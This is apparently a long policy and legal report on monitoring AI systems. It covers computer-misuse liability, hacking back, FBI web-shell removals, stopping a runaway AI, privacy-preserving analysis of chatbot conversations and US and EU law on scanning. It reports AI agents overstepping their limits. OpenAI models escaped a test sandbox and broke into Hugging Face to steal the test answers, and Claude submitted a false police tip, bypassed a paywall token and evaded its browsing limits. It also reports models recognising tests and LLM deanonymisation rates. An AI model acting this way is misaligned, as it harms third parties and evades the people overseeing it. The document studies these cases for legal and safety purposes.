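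That incident shows that filters can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show that state laws caused the problem, since developers had introduced the filters before most of the bills existed. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* describes the laws' effect on researchers as an inference. It recommends that other states copy Connecticut's definition and specify that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. Both changes would take legislators little effort, though developers would still need a way to check that a user has permission.

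### When an AI agent breaks out of a test

A group of OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to turn hundreds of known vulnerabilities into working attacks. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes how the test went wrong. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection was a service for downloading software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took them.

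Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that they carried out about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

Days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

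Anthropic reported milder cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Some involved federal, state and local government websites. The company found minimal real-world impact and sorted the cases into four categories. The table also shows how US computer-misuse law would probably treat a person who did the same thing on purpose.

| What Claude did | Would it be unauthorised access? |
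|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Very probably, because the owner never offered visitors that access. |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Probably not if anyone may use the form, though a false statement can break other laws. |
| Got round a token or fee to reach data | Possibly, depending on how real the barrier was. |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own browsing tool | Probably not, because the limits were Anthropic's and not the website's. |

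In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

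In another case, Claude requested a token that let it query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts, data that is normally sold (Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*). If the dashboard gives a token to anyone who asks, a court might find that the access was authorised.

The White House described the October cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). This wording resembles the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it is a political statement, not a legal finding.

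### Who is liable when nobody intended the access?

A person who knowingly did what OpenAI's models did would commit a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to charge the developer or its staff and prove that they intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the Act's wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude mistaken and careless access. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

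Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a clause that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. They argue that it could be reckless to disable a model's safeguards, tell it to exploit vulnerabilities and leave it any connection to the outside world. They cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

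This argument has a gap, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its models in a sandbox. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a developer that gave an agent live internet access knowing that the agent would almost certainly break in somewhere.

It is easier to prove that a developer knew its agent might break into a real system when the developer runs many tests. If an agent does so in one task out of 50,000, the chance of at least one break-in is about 86% over 100,000 independent tasks and more than 99.99% over 500,000. A developer that has measured such a rate would struggle to claim that it did not expect another break-in. Anthropic has also found that its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after the company edited a transcript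 to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Publishing such results is useful for safety but could also provide evidence of what the developer knew.

Victims who sue under the Act have to prove a violation, which includes proving the same intent. A negligence claim under state law fits better, since it requires only that the developer failed to take reasonable care. However, many US courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. If a different company used the agent, the victim might also have a claim against that company.

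British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, so it may not cover a developer that negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. The offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness about the damage, but the accused must have known that the act was unauthorised. In the EU, data protection law could partly fill the gap if an agent takes personal data, because authorities can fine companies for negligent breaches.

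US enforcement may become stricter. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases where people use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record why they reduced each safeguard, how they contained the model and who approved the decision. Such records can show that a developer was careful, but also that it knew the risk and went ahead.

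### Testing agents without the live internet

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This removes most of the legal risk, as long as the sandbox keeps the agent off the live web. But developers then have to use copies of websites to test agents that will later book flights and fill in forms on real ones. The copies may lack the errors, pop-ups and odd restrictions that provoke bad behaviour, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

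Developers can keep some of the realism by getting written permission from website owners, which makes the test authorised access as long as the agent stays within the agreed limits. They can let the agent read public pages but block it from submitting anything, though even a request to read a page can exploit a flaw. They can also check actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

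Getting permission from site owners is the safest legal option, but it is impractical when an agent visits thousands of randomly chosen sites. A developer can instead record real pages and replay them inside a sandbox. The agent might still behave differently on a live site, which the developer could check by supervising a small number of sessions after release.

### Why good intentions are no defence for breaking in

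People who take defensive action intend the access, so the uncertainty about intent that arises with AI agents does not apply. A developer that deletes a stolen copy of its model from a stranger's server intends to enter that server without authorisation. The developer's motive could lead a prosecutor not to bring charges or a judge to impose a lighter sentence, but it does not make the access lawful.

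The same applies to "hacking back", where the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computer, and to repairing a stranger's machine without asking. When Congress authorised companies to take "defensive measures" against cyber threats in 2015, it excluded measures that damage other people's systems or give unauthorised access to them. A bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's network to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, but Congress did not pass it.

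One practical reason for this strictness is that attackers often work through innocent people's computers, so a company that hacks back may disable a hospital's server instead of the attacker's. Another is that well-meant repairs can go wrong. A worm called Welchia, released in 2003, entered Windows computers, removed another worm and tried to install Microsoft's security update. Its traffic disrupted many networks, including the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

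Even a manufacturer can face a claim over an update to its own product. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a claim under the Act to proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly caused unintended damage to a car. Companies therefore have reason to get consent in the purchase contract before they send repairs to devices they have sold.

Mishcon de Reya warns that British law may not distinguish defensive from offensive intrusion. A company that intruded defensively would have to hope that prosecutors decided not to prosecute. The firm also warns that a criminal could exploit a general exception by pretending to protect others.

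### How court-ordered removals work

The Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative or protective activity by law enforcement agencies, so governments can do some of what private defenders cannot. The best-known example is the FBI's 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange, a program that many organisations use to run their email. Early that year, hackers exploited flaws in Exchange to install web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, but it did not remove web shells already installed, and hundreds remained on American servers weeks later.

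The FBI removed many of them in four steps:

1. Investigators identified the infected servers and the location of the web shell on each one.
2. On 9 April a federal judge in Texas granted a warrant to search the servers remotely and seize the web shells.
3. The FBI connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it.
4. The FBI tried to inform the owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

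The owners had not consented, and many did not know their servers were infected. A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure made such operations easier by letting one judge authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. The FBI did not repair the flaws in Exchange or search the servers for other malicious software. These limits reduced the intrusion but left the servers open to a new attack until their owners installed Microsoft's update.

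Later operations followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from about 4,200 American computers under a series of warrants. Private companies can also go to court. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained civil orders to take over the internet addresses that criminals use to control infected computers, which cuts the criminals off without changing anything on the victims' machines.

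### Stopping a runaway AI system

Some proposals for stopping a runaway AI system would raise these problems on a much larger scale. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined three last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world: shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to hunt it. He mainly considered whether these measures would work. A private company that released a hunting system would break into every computer that the hunting system entered, much as Welchia's creator did.

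A defendant could plead necessity, the argument that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. The defence would be strongest if the AI system was about to kill people and no authority could act in time. The US Supreme Court has called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise this defence when a statute does not provide for it. English courts accept a version of it only for threats of death or serious injury. The defence would almost certainly fail for a developer that deleted a stolen model because it might become dangerous one day.

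Other technical proposals avoid the problem by arranging authorisation in advance. A developer can shut down copies on its own machines, and a cloud company can suspend a customer whose contract allows it. Chip makers could build in a remote off-switch and tell buyers about it before the sale. These measures are much easier to defend legally than an intrusion, but they work only on computers whose owners have agreed to them.

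The main objection to relying on courts is that they are too slow. At the rate of the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent would carry out more than 300,000 actions in the 38 days between Microsoft's announcement and the Exchange warrant. That comparison somewhat overstates the delay courts cause, because a federal judge can approve an urgent warrant by telephone within hours. Finding the affected computers and testing a command that removes the program without damaging anything else takes longer. Developers and police could do much of that work before an emergency.

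The Exchange warrant is also an imperfect template. The rule that lets one judge cover the whole country applies to computers that hackers have damaged, not to a server whose owner willingly runs a stolen AI model. Investigators would need another ground for a warrant, such as seizing evidence of the theft. If the server is abroad, they would normally need help from the authorities there. If those authorities refuse, the remaining options are diplomacy and a secret government operation, which international law may or may not permit.

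## Can privacy-preserving methods give the same safety evidence?

Privacy-preserving methods can show a developer which failures are common, but they usually cannot find one dangerous user among millions. Removing names from conversations keeps nearly all the detail a safety team needs, but AI systems can now often identify the writers. Publishing only totals protects the writers much better, but it obscures small totals.

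### When data count as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to make conversations anonymous. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the writers. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments.

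The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, explain how to apply the ruling. Data are safely anonymous if they meet three criteria:

- no record contains a combination of details that is unique to one person;
- nobody can match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere;
- nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

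If data fail one of these criteria, the holder must examine whether someone could realistically identify a person. The risk of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. The wording may still change, because the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

Under the draft, if one person in a collection is identifiable, the whole collection counts as personal data unless the holder treats the anonymous part separately. A contract that forbids identification is not enough to make data anonymous. A company that analyses conversations on the developer's behalf is in the same legal position as the developer, whereas an independent research institute may hold data that are anonymous for the institute but not for the developer.

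Anonymising does not remove the need for a legal basis or an Article 9 exception, because it is itself a use of personal data. But the EDPB accepts that anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals counts in favour of a company that relies on legitimate interest.

### Removing identifying details

Before its replay tests, OpenAI used a kind of software that typically searches text for names, places and numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with general labels. This helps with data minimisation and limits the harm if the text leaks, but the remaining details can still identify a person.

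Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well AI models can follow such clues. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed direct identifiers. They then asked models in 15 setups, most of them with web search, to name each person. The five best setups correctly named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download correctly named 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

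The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right. In six setups with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they proposed with high confidence. This matters legally because, under the EDPB's draft, an attack is not effective if the attacker cannot tell which guesses are right.

Removing identifying details more thoroughly did not solve the problem. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already traced to their speakers. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it would also spoil many safety tests. For example, a developer cannot properly judge a model's medical advice if software has changed the patient's age and illness.

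The people in this study had put an unusual amount of information about themselves online. Match rates for real interviews are lower but still troubling. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Wen and Li matched 43 of them (3.4%) to a person or their public work. Scientists are easier to find because they describe research they have published. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific works.

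Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, believe they identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, though nobody can fully verify the matches. They also tested their AI agents on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing direct identifiers from the users' profiles. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

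If the 3.4% figure applied to a replay test with 300,000 conversations, about 10,000 of them would be traceable, although many chats reveal less about the writer than an interview does. Under the EDPB's draft, even one traceable conversation makes the whole sample personal data.

### Invented conversations

A developer can have one model write test messages for the new model to answer, instead of using real users' messages. The safety team describes the kinds of users and situations it wants. If the users are entirely fictional, the test needs no legal basis under the GDPR. If the descriptions come from real conversations, the developer needs a legal basis for using those, and the resulting test conversations may not be anonymous. Wen and Li's 822 interviews were synthetic, and models traced nearly half of them to real people.

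Synthetic text can look convincing. Wen and Li showed 30 people 50 real and 50 synthetic interviews, and the participants told the two kinds apart with 49.3% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Models may be harder to fool than people, since a copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests as tests.

Invented conversations, like other written tests, can show that a new model gives bad advice to an imaginary suicidal user. However realistic they are, they cannot show how many real users will receive such advice, so a developer still needs some information about real use to forecast how often a failure will occur.

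### Summaries and clusters

Anthropic's Clio provides such information without showing anyone the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the original version, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what the user wants to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
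2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

This intrudes less on users because no employee reads their messages. It also lets a developer share results with outsiders if the descriptions are anonymous.

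In spring 2026, Anthropic tried such sharing with teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the clusters and totals. Some clusters revealed misuse of Claude, and Anthropic passed the aggregated results to its own safety staff.

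The main scientific problem was that nobody could check the results against the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used, where they could read the originals. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected such an error.

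Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. Cluster descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it was. Clusters are therefore better for discovering failures than for measuring how common they are, so Anthropic advises against using them to measure how common a harm is and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

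Privacy-preserving methods can also guide invented tests. Anthropic tested which tasks its model Claude Mythos Preview prefers, and drew on patterns in real use for 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to a web page about the tool, *Clio*. The test was part of an assessment of the model's welfare, but a developer could design safety tests in the same way.

Whether the clusters fully protect users is disputed. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the pilot's results. The team identified nobody, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project.

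*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from tests on a copy of Clio. The researchers hid synthetic medical chats among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a user's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models running the system, the attacker inferred the user's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. Among 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract an illness from only 2% of the target chats, but every illness extracted was correct.

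Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It argues that an outsider would not know when a study was taking place or what question it addressed, and that the added conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know those details. The attack is probably impractical against most users today, but Clio's protection depends on assumptions about what attackers know and can do.

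### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people without such assumptions, because it limits mathematically how much one record can change the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *M* is the method that produces the result, *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of possible results. Lower values of the privacy parameter *ε* give stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

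The guarantee that differential privacy offers is close to one of the EDPB's tests for anonymity, which compares what someone could infer from the data with and without a person's record. It therefore gives a developer perhaps its best argument that published statistics are anonymous.

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users asked for a certain kind of dangerous advice. It counts each user once and adds a random number, which may be negative. With the usual method, the standard deviation of this noise is about √2/*ε*, or 14 when *ε* is 0.1. If the developer publishes only noisy counts of 63 or more, a count whose true value is zero will pass about once in 1,000 attempts.

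| Users who show the pattern | Noisy count in 95% of cases | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to 30 | 0.10% |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 0.13% |
| 30 | 0 to 60 | 2% |
| 90 | 60 to 120 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 2,970 to 3,030 | Almost 100% |

In 95% of cases, the noise changes a count of 3,000 users by at most about 1%, but it makes a count of three practically indistinguishable from zero. A replay test with 300,000 conversations would produce about three examples of a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The developer would need nine million conversations to get about 90 examples and publish the result with this protection. The developer could still see the exact count internally, but outsiders could not check it.

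The protection also depends on what counts as one record. Urania, a system by Liu and colleagues at Google, protects single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations has weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. To protect a person who may contribute 20 conversations to a count, the developer would have to add 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 280.

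Urania is a differentially private alternative to Clio. It adds noise when it forms clusters and again when it measures their size, and it skips clusters that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it cannot copy names from them.

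Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. As they lowered the privacy parameter for clustering from 10 to 2, the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge rated their summaries separately.

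Much more data can make strong protection practical. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They kept the total privacy parameter at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 clusters. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Random sampling helps keep the parameter this low, because an observer cannot know whether a particular conversation was in the sample. The study examined ordinary use, and a search for rare dangers would lose much more information.

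*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) confirms that differentially private methods can miss categories too rare to pass the threshold. Its system uses a model to suggest additional categories from general knowledge, then releases a synthetic table whose rows describe no real conversation but preserve many of the data's statistical relationships. On WildChat, answers to factual questions about the data were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate with this table than with the best earlier method. A safety team could use the approach to include a category such as "nerve agents" even if the data did not reveal it, but the noise added for privacy would still hide three such requests among millions.

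### Secure hardware and encrypted computation

An outside tester may need more detail than a table of noisy totals. A secure enclave lets the tester run software on conversations without seeing them. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The developer loads the conversations and the tester's program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed proof of which program is running, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

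This solves much of the problem of disclosing users' messages to outsiders, and can also keep the test questions secret from the developer. The GDPR may still apply to the tester. The EDPB says that someone who helps decide why and how personal data are used can be legally responsible even without access to the data.

Enclaves also have technical limits. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer. A developer that hosts its own enclave would have that access, so an independent data centre would be safer. An enclave does not make its results anonymous either, since a badly designed test could output a user's message. Chen and colleagues note that Google has therefore combined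 enclaves with differential privacy in a system that summarises text.

Encrypted computation protects data without relying on trusted chips. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. With multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Both work well for simple tasks such as finding the customers two companies have in common.

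Running a large language model this way is much slower. PUMA, a 2023 system, took about five minutes to produce one token, or piece of a word, with a seven-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours. Newer systems are faster, but even one 1,000 times faster than PUMA would need about seven months to answer 300,000 prompts on a single installation. For now, secure hardware is the more practical choice for replay tests.

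### Why rare dangerous users disappear

These privacy methods are designed to hide the individuals that monitoring is meant to find. Clio would have dropped a cluster that contained only the messages of the Florida woman who wrote about shooting people at a sheriff's office. Even if it had kept her messages in a larger cluster, nobody could have used the cluster's description to send the police to her home. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour.

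However, finding a model's rare failures, unlike finding rare dangerous users, does not require knowing who wrote each prompt. OpenAI's replay test removed only identifying details and kept the rest of the text, so it could measure failures that occurred in a few of every 100,000 answers from the new model. That text probably remained personal data, so using it brought legal obligations that noisy totals would have avoided.

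A cluster can also reveal a group of dangerous users, such as several hundred accounts that start asking for help with the same fraud, even if no single account stands out. The safety team can then write a classifier to monitor for that fraud. This is less intrusive than having staff search conversations for unknown problems, but finding the individual accounts still requires access to identifiable conversations. It also produces false alarms, as any search for rare events does.

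### Services the developer cannot read

Some AI services make central monitoring impossible by design. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run models on servers built so that the company cannot read users' requests. Other models run entirely on the user's phone or computer, and their developer may never learn that someone is using them. A developer without access to conversations needs no legal basis for scanning them and has no archive that hackers could steal or a court could order it to hand over.

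It also cannot recognise a pattern across conversations, ban a dangerous user or warn the police. Safeguards then have to work at the moment of the request. The model can refuse, or a classifier on the device can block an answer without reporting it. This may be enough for a suicidal user who needs a crisis line number, but someone planning an attack can try again as often as they like.

A person who runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions to the models' prompts, the rate of correct identifications fell from 75% to 22%. But two of their five best setups used open-weight models, which people with suitable hardware can run themselves without those instructions. Private use of AI can therefore make it easier to violate other people's privacy without anyone noticing.

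Differential privacy can restore some information about common problems. In April 2025 Apple described a method for learning about users' emails without collecting them. Apple writes synthetic emails and sends numerical versions of them to the devices of people who have agreed to share analytics. Each device checks which synthetic email is most similar to a few of the user's recent emails and returns a noisy answer. Apple learns which synthetic emails are most typical, but not what any user wrote. A developer could use a similar method to estimate how often people discuss suicide with a model on their phones, but could not use it to identify a person who needs help.

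### Do privacy technologies weaken legal oversight?

Companies also benefit when they cannot see data, because regulators and courts cannot demand data the companies do not have. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use privacy technologies and safety claims to weaken legal oversight, both by avoiding existing laws and by influencing future ones.

Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read messages avoids the cost of moderating them and answering many police requests. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an advert online later bought the product in a shop. Google emphasised that neither company could see the other's identifiable customer data, but it still learned in more detail how consumers behave. Synthetic data can serve a similar purpose if a developer argues that it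 generated the data rather than collecting them from anyone.

Companies influence future laws partly by presenting themselves as the experts on safety. Yew and Judge note that companies describe AI testing as a young science and use this to argue for voluntary commitments rather than detailed legal duties. In 2021, Google told EU legislators that a focus on privacy technologies would make it hard to prove compliance with the dataset rules in the draft AI Act.

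Yew and Judge do not argue that these technologies fail to protect people, and the best reply starts from that concession. A company's selfish motive for using encryption does not weaken it, and the law often calls for these methods. The GDPR requires data minimisation, and Article 4a of the AI Act lets developers use sensitive data to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. In its draft, the EDPB also closes off the simplest ways to avoid the law. It treats encryption as reversible, warns that synthetic data can reveal real people and requires a legal basis for anonymisation.

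The reply is weaker on who checks the companies' claims. Anthropic wrote the threat model for its audit, selected the auditors and decided that the kind of attack Annamalai and colleagues describe was impractical. It also chose research partners it already knew, although it let them publish findings inconvenient for the company and it released the aggregated data.

Differential privacy is easier to check because anyone can verify the mathematics of a published method. But outsiders also need to know that the company ran that method with the stated privacy parameter. A secure enclave could prove which program was running, as long as the company does not control the building that houses the computer.

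## What can regulators require, and what must they leave voluntary?

Regulators can require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and open their own records to auditors. A duty to search users' conversations is much harder to justify. In the United States, such a duty could prevent prosecutors from using what the searches find, and EU law forbids member states from imposing a general duty of this kind on hosting services. Canada is considering a narrower duty that would require a chatbot to recognise a crisis and interrupt the conversation.

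### Reporting and searching in US law

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, an online service that learns of apparent CSAM on its systems must report it to the clearing house NCMEC and preserve the reported material for a year. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. But the same section states that companies do not have to monitor their users or search for such material.

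This protects the reports from constitutional challenge, because the private search doctrine covers companies that search on their own initiative. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of child sexual exploitation argued that federal law had turned Yahoo and Facebook into agents of the government. Yahoo had investigated after a tip from a money-transfer company, and Facebook had searched his accounts after receiving official demands for information about him. The appeals court rejected the argument because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted by de Mello Barreto), and both companies had been free not to search.

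A law that ordered developers to scan every conversation for plans to build biological weapons would remove that freedom. The closest precedent is a 1989 Supreme Court case about drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Federal rules required some tests and merely allowed others, but the Court treated both kinds as government searches. It included the optional tests because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results. Scans by AI developers could therefore count as government searches even if no law required them, for instance if legislators overrode developers' privacy promises and gave officials access to whatever the scans found.

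### How a duty to search could endanger prosecutions

If a compulsory scan is a government search, it normally needs a warrant based on suspicion of a particular person, and a scan of all users has neither the warrant nor the suspicion. A defendant could therefore ask the court to exclude the flagged messages and any evidence the police found because of them, such as weapons in the defendant's home.

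A duty to scan would also endanger prosecutions that rely on reports from companies that already scan voluntarily. If these companies produce nine out of ten useful reports, the duty would add at most the tenth, but defendants in all ten cases could argue that the government had ordered the search. Prosecutors could reply that the companies in nine of those cases would have scanned anyway, but they would have to win that argument in court.

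Some prosecutions would survive. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that courts need not exclude evidence if officers reasonably relied on a statute that a court later found unconstitutional. That rule would mainly protect early cases, because officers could no longer rely on the statute once a court had struck it down.

A compulsory search can also be constitutional without a warrant if it serves a special need other than ordinary law enforcement. The Court upheld the railway tests because they were meant to prevent accidents. In 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. A duty to scan conversations and refuse dangerous requests would resemble the railway tests, while a duty to scan and report users to the police would look more like the hospital's tests.

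Courts might also decide that people cannot expect privacy in what they tell a chatbot. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that legal privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure. Privilege protects confidential dealings with a lawyer and follows different rules from the Fourth Amendment, so the decision is only weak evidence of how courts may treat scanning.

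### Does a duty to report discourage companies from looking?

A company that must report only what it finds can avoid the duty by finding nothing, as de Mello Barreto warned. Meta, for example, reports abuse material from public Facebook pages but cannot detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

Companies subject to the same law differ widely in how many reports they submit to NCMEC. In 2023 Meta's services submitted about 30.6 million and Google about 1.5 million, while Apple submitted 267. Apple had abandoned a plan to check photographs before they reached its cloud storage, partly because privacy groups objected. A gap that wide mainly reflects how hard each company looks. The figures do not measure how much abuse each service hosts, because the services differ and many reports concern copies of the same image.

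The same figures count against the strongest version of the objection. Companies submitted tens of millions of reports although no federal law required them to search, so many evidently have other reasons to do so, such as their reputation, pressure from advertisers and the wish to keep abusers off their services. AI developers have similar reasons, and the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and other deaths have given them another.

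Legislators can require developers to publish whether they monitor conversations, for which dangers and with what results. This would reduce the incentive not to look, without ordering a search, because customers and journalists could see who had stopped. But the US Constitution also limits compulsory publication. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish the number of police referrals would be easier to defend, because that number is a fact rather than an opinion on a controversial subject.

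### Compulsory records on the model of banks

Legislators could instead order developers to keep records that the police may consult later. US banks have had such a duty since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The original rules made them keep copies of most cheques over $100 and report cash transactions over $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

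According to De Mello Barreto, three features of the Act persuaded the Court: the government could not obtain the stored records without legal process, the duties covered specific kinds of transactions, and the records were clearly connected to fighting crime. An equivalent law for AI would cover a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would store only conversations involving those dangers, and investigators would need a court's permission to read them.

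Conversations reveal different things from cheques, and courts in later cases have treated that difference as legally relevant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant, after asking his email provider to preserve them. A federal appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied on a statute in good faith. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for 127 days of a suspect's mobile phone location records, even though the phone companies held them as ordinary business records.

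The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* depended largely on three features of the data, which de Mello Barreto applies to AI:

| Feature in *Carpenter* | Application to conversations with AI |
|---|---|
| The data are deeply revealing. | People tell chatbots their thoughts directly, whereas location data only allow others to infer them. |
| The data are broad and comprehensive. | Use was growing fast when de Mello Barreto wrote in March 2025, and by October ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. |
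| The collection is inescapable and automatic. | This is the weakest point, because users choose what to type, but it grows stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software. |

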